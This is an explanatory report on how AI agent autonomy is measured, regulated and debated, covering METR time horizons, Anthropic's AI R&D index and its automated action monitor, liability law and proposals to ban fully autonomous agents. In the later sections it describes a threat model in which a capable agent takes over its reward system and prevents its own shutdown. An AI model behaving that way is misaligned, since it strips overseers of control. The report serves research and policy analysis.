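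Agents did more work per prompt for users who understood the task, typically taking 12 actions for an expert and five for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python could be an expert if she knew exactly which rules a Python script had to enforce. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

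These comparisons adjust for differences in the kind and value of the work. However, Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that was going well could have made the user look more expert.

The study and the February measurements of turn length both leave out sessions that a program starts with no user present. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. They may also be the most autonomous, so the published figures describe agents with a person nearby better than agents working alone.

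### Ratings from outside the companies

Outside researchers usually can't see private sessions, so some rate agents from code and documents. Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score the code that organises an agent's work, without running the agent. They assess the impact the agent's actions could have and the oversight the code provides for, and demonstrate the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework. An inspector of the refund agent would find the payment tool, then check whether the program waits for the clerk before using it.

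This method takes few resources and avoids the danger of testing a harmful agent. It shows what an agent is built to do, but not whether users read what they approve, and outsiders can't use it on products whose code is secret.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, mainly from public information, and rated them on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Chat assistants were at Levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms could change level, because people are closely involved in configuring an agent but much less involved once it is running. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers had disclosed no internal safety test results. The index lets readers compare different companies' products, but it rates how a product is meant to work, not how customers use it.

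Independent usage data would be better, and researchers have begun to assemble it for chatbots. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the AI Observatory combined seven datasets of conversations that about 5,000 people had agreed to share. The project found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would have removed 48% of them, and that it disproportionately affected personal and sensitive uses. The project did not cover agents, but company studies of agents could have similar gaps.

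### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what models can do alone is the time horizon published by the research institute METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply success falls, then

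chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

An agent can still fail tasks much shorter than its 50% time horizon, *h*. If *h* is 16 hours and, for illustration, *k* is 1, the agent would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The February study reports that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from about seven. Because the 16-hour figure is a lower bound, it can't be used to calculate a precise growth rate.

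A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend two hours on it and fail. The February study's five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5 is therefore consistent with its 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. METR's tests also have no user interruptions or real consequences, whereas Claude Code's users can stop it at any time.

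METR's test tasks are tidier than most jobs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that they leave out much of the complexity of research, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. Short tasks can also be hard for agents. A person can deal with the complaint to the refund agent about a broken lamp and a cut hand in a few minutes, but an agent with a 16-hour horizon could still miss the injury.

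### Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's index

Epoch AI proposed a more direct measure for the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI models. It divided this work into more than 60 tasks, such as choosing experiments, writing code and monitoring training runs, and rated how far AI automates each. The table gives its six ratings, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5, with a hypothetical example for monitoring a training run.

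| Rating | What the AI contributes | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer watches the run alone |
| AL1 | Occasional convenience | She asks what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assistance that speeds up parts of the work | It writes a script to plot results, and she checks it |
| AL3 | Large pieces of work under close direction | It diagnoses a fault she points out, and she decides on the repair |
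| AL4 | Most of the task, from a general request | It finds and repairs faults, and she supervises and approves |
| AL5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | It finds faults, repairs them and restarts the run alone |

Epoch AI says its ratings are quite subjective. The scale also combines what a model can do with what a company permits. If Anthropic required an engineer's approval before any restart, monitoring could never reach AL5, no matter how good the model became.

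Anthropic used the scale to build an index of its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D (work at AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so AL3, where humans closely direct the work, was still the most common level. Anthropic found no area of the work it measured at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Claude made most of the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge work that AI produced, and the lack of a standard method. If Claude overrates AI's part in projects, the 26% figure is too high. A constant bias would affect the comparison with February less, as long as Anthropic used the same rater and kinds of records for both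 months. A modest bias could not explain an increase this large.

Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. A human may supervise each piece of AL4 work, but automated systems do nearly all the checking of individual actions.

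### Faster research without full autonomy

AI can speed up research a great deal while people stay in charge. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed about 80% of it to AI use, also with wide uncertainty.

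METR found that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, but it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. He summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

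Staff gave much larger estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Slower parts of the work, such as waiting for computing power or choosing what to try, limit the overall gain. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12) times as fast. Doubling the overall speed would then require AI to speed up only about 55% of the work.

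Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR also relied on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement.

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The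 next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this decision on the models it expects to build, not on those it had observed.

### Roadmaps and forecasts

OpenAI has treated autonomy as a stage of technical progress. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company used five stages internally: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. Although the list puts agents after reasoners, companies deployed agents before their models reasoned reliably, which is one reason those agents need supervision.

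OpenAI's more recent goals are narrower. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still working under human supervision.

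Its supporting figures show heavy use more clearly than independence. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. That is about 25 hours of running time, which four agents could supply by working in parallel for just over six hours each, without any of them having to work alone for long. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

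Time horizons show roughly how much the assumed growth rate matters. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 and assumes eight-hour working days.

| Doubling time | Horizon in spring 2027 | Horizon in spring 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 128 hours, or 16 days | 1,024 hours, or about six months of work |
| Seven months | 52 hours, or six to seven days | 172 hours, or about a month of work |

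By OpenAI's target date, the faster rate gives a horizon six times as long as the slower rate does. Neither row shows that a model with such a horizon could run a research programme.

Some forecasters expect full automation very soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi interprets METR's assessment as showing that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. He says a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck. METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this answer, and its understanding of the question changed several times during the work.

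According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the effects of AI will take decades to spread because organisations and institutions adapt slowly, however capable the models are. Their claim is about the wider economy, so rapid automation inside AI companies would not refute it. A company can change how its own engineers work much faster than a hospital system can change how it prescribes drugs.

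On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him and is sceptical of such warnings from a newly listed company, objecting that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay he announced to its next training run. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already found the evidence too thin for good forecasts and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. astrangeattractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures to fill this gap, including how researchers spend their time and how well oversight systems work.

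### What the missed dates for driverless cars predict

Makers of self-driving cars have announced ambitious dates before. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. Tesla didn't put its first few Cybercabs into commercial service until September 2026, and Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022.

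Self-driving car companies could demonstrate cars that drove themselves most of the time, but removing the driver took much longer because the remaining failures were rare, varied and sometimes fatal. When driverless taxis arrived, they operated in selected areas, as Waymo's did in Phoenix in 2020.

A similar delay could separate agents that usually succeed from agents that nobody needs to check. In the illustrative curve above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks. To succeed on 99% of them, it would need a horizon of 1,584 hours, which is between six and seven more doublings. Those would take a little over two years at four months per doubling, or nearly four years at seven. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which is uncertain over such a long extrapolation. But it shows how models could improve rapidly on METR's measure while users still had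 reason to check most long tasks.

The history of driverless cars is a poorer guide to how quickly agents will take over work where mistakes are easy to undo. A coding agent can run its tests, discard a bad attempt and start over, but a car cannot undo a crash. A company can copy a better agent to thousands of users in hours, while a robotaxi company has to build cars and win approval city by city. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents also now help to design their successors, which driverless cars did not do.

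The missed dates are famous partly because they were missed, so they make such forecasts seem to fail more often than they do. OpenAI met its September 2026 date by its own definition and measurements, and Greenblatt's forecast for the same year now looks too low. The record of driverless cars is most relevant to promises that a system will work everywhere unsupervised. OpenAI has not promised that for 2028, since its automated researcher would still have human supervisors.

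## How do laws and standards use levels of autonomy?

Laws use autonomy in three main ways. Driving law sorts automated features into categories, which help determine who is responsible for an offence or a crash. The European Union's AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system but does not grade it, and bases most duties on what people use the system for. US policy on weapons requires a certain quality of human judgement, regardless of what the machine can do.

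### Driving law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of SAE's six levels. Ministers first decide whether a car can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without anyone monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. Ministers then label each feature either "no-user-in-charge" or "user-in-charge", which means a person on board must be in a position to take control.

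Suppose a woman reads a book while a user-in-charge feature drives her through a motorway queue. If the car breaks a traffic rule, she commits no offence, because section 47 protects her from liability for the way the car drives. The car then issues a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to take control. If she ignores it and an offence happens after the period ends, she normally loses her protection, unless the offence happened because the car didn't deal safely with her failure to respond in the way its authorisation required. She is always liable for unpaid tolls, and she would lose her protection if she had tampered with the car to make the feature work where ministers hadn't authorised it. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time (sections 48 and 51 of the UK Parliament text).

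The Act also limits what a carmaker can demand of her. Ministers must set requirements designed to give her enough time to prepare and take over, and to keep the car driving safely in the meantime. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the car still meets the test. The company isn't simply prosecuted in the driver's place, but ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems, much as a control centre does for a driverless metro.

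None of this applied on British roads by June 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the safety principles would come before it in 2027, and ministers cannot authorise any car until the principles take effect. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. New rules restricting marketing terms that blur self-driving with driver assistance will apply sooner, from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

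German law also uses categories, with different consequences. Under the Road Traffic Act, a person using a "highly or fully automated" function may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car signals her to, or when it should be obvious to her that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. The law still counts her as the driver. Since 2021 the Act has also allowed "autonomous" functions with no driver in approved areas, provided a "technical supervisor" can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres from outside it. In either case, the car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims even if not at fault. Using an automated or autonomous function raises the cap on the keeper's liability for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million. Britain, by contrast, uses the category mainly to relieve the person on board of criminal blame.

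The United Nations adopted its first global rules on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which fall under two different treaties. Countries that signed the treaty behind Regulation No. 26 are expected to start adopting all or part of that regulation, but can decline if they explain why in writing (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

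The UN rules also distinguish two types of feature. Type 1 relies on a "fallback user", a person who takes over, and type 2 does not, as SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains. A manufacturer has to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). It does this mainly with a safety management system, a reasoned safety case and monitoring after sale, and relies less on pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

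These rules govern which cars regulators may approve and leave compensation to national law, but their details could matter in court. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists proposals made for an October 2026 meeting by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council. The proposals would require the car to switch off its own films and games when a handover begins, and to bring itself to a safe stop if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out. They would also make clear that an early warning does not start the handover. In a country where liability moves to the person at the end of a fixed period, when that period starts could decide who was responsible for a crash.

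UN rules published on EUR-Lex cite SAE's Levels 3 to 5 by number to distinguish automated driving from driver assistance, under which the driver always remains responsible.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". *Measuring AI agent autonomy* quotes the Act's explanation that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act does not specify how many levels there are. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a low threshold, under which a system qualifies if it can produce an output that nobody has specified exactly, even if a person has to type in the input.

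Duties then depend mostly on what the AI is used for. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision. Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the online shop's refund agent is not high-risk even if it pays customers without supervision. The shop would mainly have to tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border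 work.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent used for hiring falls under the Act's high-risk rules, and the developer of the underlying model may have separate duties. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", it can consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

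Basing duties on use prevents a company from escaping them by adding an approval button to its hiring tool. But the Act can miss risks that come from an agent's independence. For example, the shop could connect its refund agent to a bank account holding $1 million without making the agent high-risk.

### Human judgement over weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 divides weapons into semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets an operator has selected, and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can stop it.

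The Directive requires designers of both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon, so "levels" doesn't refer to a scale here. A weapon's category does affect how it is approved, since most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Directive exempts some supervised defences, including those that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks.

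A standard that requires human judgement is harder to meet in name only than one that requires a human in the loop. If the shop's clerk sees only a sum to approve, she is in the loop but can hardly exercise judgement. The drawback of a judgement standard is that reviewers can disagree about what is appropriate, with no number to settle the question.

### Instruments for AI agents

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and make users responsible too. It describes a range of human involvement, from an agent that proposes while a person acts to one that works while a person observes. No legal duty depends on where an agent falls in this range.

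In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative was announced as covering security, agents' identities and how agents from different companies work together, and it did not propose an autonomy scale.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary published in 2022, has numbered levels from 0, where an operator fully controls the system, to 6. Levels 0 to 5 resemble SAE's, with assistance at Level 1, a person ready to take over at Level 3 and full automation at Level 5. ISO uses the word "autonomy" only for Level 6, where a system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside control. The refund agent would be at Level 5 at most, so it would not be autonomous in ISO's sense, although it easily meets the AI Act's definition.

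| Instrument | Does it use levels? | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Two kinds of feature | Whether the person on board answers for the driving |
| German Road Traffic Act | Automated and autonomous functions | Whether the car needs a driver |
| UN rules on automated driving | Two kinds of feature | Whether the system may rely on a person as fallback |
| EU AI Act | No grades | Autonomy affects coverage and the strength of oversight |
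| US Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous and autonomous | Whether senior officials review the weapon |
| Singapore's framework | A range of human involvement | No legal duty |
| NIST's agent initiative | None announced | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Seven, from 0 to 6 | Nothing, since it is a vocabulary |

The binding rules use two categories of autonomy or none. International shipping regulators also moved in this direction when they dropped a four-degree scale of autonomy from their 2026 code. A law that determines guilt needs a boundary that a court can apply, and each extra level adds another boundary that people can dispute.

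### Should liability follow the level?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder and colleagues at the European think tank Interface, proposes tying liability for AI agents to their level of autonomy, as driving law does for cars. It sorts agents into five levels according to how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. Liability would rest largely with the user at Levels 1 and 2 and more with developers at Level 5.

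Soder and colleagues argue that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. A user who cannot see or stop an agent's steps can do little to prevent harm, while the developer can add limits and warnings. They also expect this approach to lead to better products. If courts held Level 5 agents to a higher standard, developers might prefer to build Level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before spending money. They suggest that Level 5 might even justify strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

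In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text the user is still responsible at Level 3. Courts would need a clear answer on Level 3, where an agent does much of the work and a person is still supposed to check it. The brief also describes British users as liable when they are "in charge" of a car, although section 47 protects the user-in-charge.

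Interface acknowledges that cars work in a more bounded domain than agents, that the British scheme has no track record on the road, and that no authority approves agents before sale. It also warns that users might deploy very independent agents carelessly if they expected developers to pay, so it wants both to bear some liability.

A developer could declare a low level to avoid liability. Suppose a supplier's refund agent handles 400 refunds a day and overpays eight customers by $120 each, a loss of $960. If the agent works alone, the supplier bears the loss under a strict version of the proposal. The supplier can lower the level and move the loss to the shop by adding an approval button. If the shop's clerk catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught, the loss falls to about $829, but her time costs another $200. The total rises to $1,029 a day, and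 the shop pays all of it. Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify an agent's claimed level, but verification wouldn't help here because the claim would be true. British law makes this harder for carmakers because ministers choose the category and the handover must give the person a realistic chance to take control.

Users can also change the level themselves, as when a developer using Claude Code switches from approving each command to bypassing permissions. If liability followed the level in use, she would reduce her own liability by turning off the checks. A better rule would hold her responsible for the choice, as the British Act does for people who tamper with a car. But Anthropic supplies the bypass setting, so using it isn't quite tampering, and a court might reasonably divide the loss between her and Anthropic. The court would at least need a record of the setting at the time.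 The British Act requires authorisations to ensure that people can tell which feature was running at any moment, and Soder and colleagues want similar logs for agents.

Many agents also work at several levels at once. The shop's coding agent edits files alone but needs approval to publish. Suppose it introduces a fault while editing, the developer approves publication without noticing, and the checkout charges customers twice. The agent's high autonomy in editing suggests the supplier is responsible, but the developer's approval suggests the shop is. Driving law avoids much of this problem by classifying one feature at a time, though ministers can treat features separately only if each is a distinct capability. This approach is hard to apply to an open-ended agent because it has no fixed list of features to classify.

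Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that at the highest level of permitted autonomy the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. By their reasoning, a shop that lets an agent pay refunds unsupervised should answer for that decision. The two views are compatible if the shop answers to its customers and can then recover money from a supplier whose product was defective.

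EU law already allows some claims of this kind without using levels. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as a system learns after deployment. Courts can presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. Member states must apply the Directive by December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the shop recover its overpaid refunds. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability.

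Levels of autonomy are easier to defend as evidence than as a legal rule. Much of Soder and colleagues' brief uses them as evidence, to help a court judge what care each party could have taken. The court could then consider what the clerk saw on her screen as well as whether she clicked "approve".

The British scheme makes a company answerable for each car, and this may be its most transferable part. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends defining a similar role for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, to settle who is responsible for operating them. The same approach could work for software agents, because a customer who got the wrong refund would know which company to pursue without first establishing the agent's level of autonomy.

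## Should fully autonomous agents be built?

The proposals on liability assume that companies will build very independent agents and address who should pay when one causes harm. Some researchers argue that nobody should build the most independent ones. Their opponents reply that people are poor supervisors, that agents waiting for approval will lose out to those that act without it, and that a ban would fail. Much of the dispute depends on what "fully autonomous" means.

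### What a ban would cover

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of full autonomy. They use the term for any agent that writes and runs new code and, more narrowly, for one whose code goes "beyond predefined constraints". At Feng and colleagues' top level of autonomy, the user can only observe the agent or switch it off. At the European aviation regulator's highest level, nobody can override the system. Reavis's top level is for agents that can set their own goals. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence.

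The table applies these definitions to three imaginary systems. The online shop's coding agent works in an isolated environment and needs approval to publish. The shop's refund agent can pay customers up to $200 on its own, and the manager can switch it off. The third agent has been told to "grow the business". It writes whatever software it needs, has access to everything the company owns, and has no off switch.

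| What makes an agent "fully autonomous" | Coding agent | Refund agent | "Grow the business" agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes and runs new code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its code goes beyond predefined constraints | No | No | Yes |
| The user can only observe it or switch it off | No | Yes | Yes, without the off switch |
| Nobody can override it | No | No | Yes |
| It sets its own goals | No | No | Not necessarily |
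| It combines autonomy, generality and intelligence | No | No | Yes, if it is capable enough |

Banning the third agent would affect almost no products on sale, but banning agents from writing and running code would outlaw ordinary coding agents.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified 14 values that people attach to agents and judged how handing over more control to agents would affect each one.

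| Value | What happens as autonomy increases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors cascade from one step to the next | Risk rises |
| Consistency | Several sources of variation compound | Risk rises |
| Flexibility | The agent can damage more of the systems it connects to, such as a bank account | Risk rises |
| Humanlikeness | Users may rely on the agent too much or grow attached to it | Risk rises |
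| Privacy | Personal data moves further from human control | Risk rises |
| Safety | Steps that look safe separately combine to cause harm | Risk rises |
| Security | An attacker who hijacks the agent can do more with it | Risk rises |
| Trust | People believe a system that is usually right even when it is wrong | Risk rises |
| Truthfulness | False information spreads further and can target individuals | Risk rises |
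| Assistiveness | Users get more help, but some workers lose their jobs | Mixed |
| Efficiency | Work goes faster, but errors take time to find and fix | Mixed |
| Equity | Agents could make some situations fairer, but may replace workers | Mixed |
| Relevance | Results suit each user better, but may reinforce prejudices | Mixed |
| Sustainability | Agents may find environmental solutions, but use energy and water | Mixed |

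These are reasoned judgements, not findings from accident rates, and some are stronger than others. Mitchell and colleagues say that humanlikeness carries benefits and risks at every level of agent, which gives no reason to think its risk rises with autonomy. They describe security risk as jumping at the top level more than rising steadily. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can stop it contacting outsiders, but at the top level the agent writes its own code and can open a breach they didn't foresee.

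Giving an agent more control increases the chance that nobody stops its mistakes. This makes that agent riskier, as long as the person supervising it prevents more harm than she causes. But a more autonomous agent can still be safer than a different, less autonomous one.

Suppose the refund agent and the coding agent each make a serious mistake once in 100 runs. The refund agent works alone, but its cap limits the loss to $200, so its expected loss is at most $2 per run. The coding agent has a reviewer that stops 89% of its mistakes, but if the agent can delete a database worth $100,000, its expected loss is $110 per run. Anthropic's ratings of a million agent actions also included some work with high autonomy and low risk, and some with low autonomy and high risk.

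Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This is hard to accept under their broader definition, since a coding agent that can write and run a new test is more useful than one that can't. The claim is much more plausible for agents that exceed their constraints, because the shop can deliberately widen the limits if it wants its agent to do more.

They also consider the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could improve our understanding of human intelligence, compensate for human error or help end hunger. They reply that even an artificial general intelligence should leave people some control. They cite an incident in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

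Those people had independent evidence, which a clerk who sees only "Refund $160" and an approve button lacks. The example is therefore a better argument for giving reviewers something to check against than for adding approval buttons. Mitchell seems to agree that the quality of safeguards matters. In the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said companies were developing and deploying agents without matching advances in security and privacy.

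### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is about future agents that could do almost anything a person can. Developers train agents partly by rewarding success. A sufficiently capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of the reward system and then preventing anyone from switching the agent off. This wouldn't require malice, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Training an AI to imitate people may not be safer, since people also deceive others to protect their interests.

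Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for careful study before anyone takes a potentially extreme risk of unknown probability.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that an agent needs three things to be dangerous: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and only estimate probabilities.

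It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that might explain the available data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit the data well. An inference machine would then average over those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

For example, suppose an agent asks to delete customer records that look like duplicates. There is a 60% chance that they are leftover copies and a 40% chance that they belong to different people who share an address. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would approve the deletion. Scientist AI would estimate a 40% chance of destroying different customers' records, and a rule that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop it. Bengio and colleagues therefore see Scientist AI both as a research tool and as a check on agents that other people build.

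The proposal depends on keeping Scientist AI from becoming an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if somebody asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent, because it is the most effective resource its owner has.

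Bengio and colleagues would avoid rewarding Scientist AI for results in the real world. It would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to assume that nobody would act on its answer, so it would have no reason to steer events. Each question would have one correct probability, so the system would have no room to choose an answer for its effects. But a real neural network would only approximate that probability, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need to understand better how agency might emerge. Researchers have also tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using much smaller networks than the leading models.

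Even if Scientist AI didn't develop agency by itself, Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could add it by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, using other software to do it, and including the result in the next question. This is essentially the loop that turns a language model into a refund agent, and it requires no change to the model. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, along with security measures and laws. Those checks might work while a responsible owner runs the system, but they wouldn't stop a thief who copied the model without them.

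### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre objects to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, not to all agents. He argues that this combination makes people so effective and so different from existing software. AI that matched the best people on all three could replace them, and he doubts that anyone could control AI far beyond human ability. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as it doesn't fully combine all three and people can control it.

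In the Tool AI chapter of Keep the Future Human, he counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. Bengio and colleagues similarly think people might be able to operate narrow agents safely, such as software that drives a car, if the agents' limited abilities make a loss of control unlikely enough. Neither position rules out letting the shop's refund agent work alone.

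An agent's generality and intelligence come largely from its model, while its autonomy depends on settings and surrounding software. The same model could run both a tightly limited refund agent and a broad business agent, so a rule based only on the model would either ban both or allow both.

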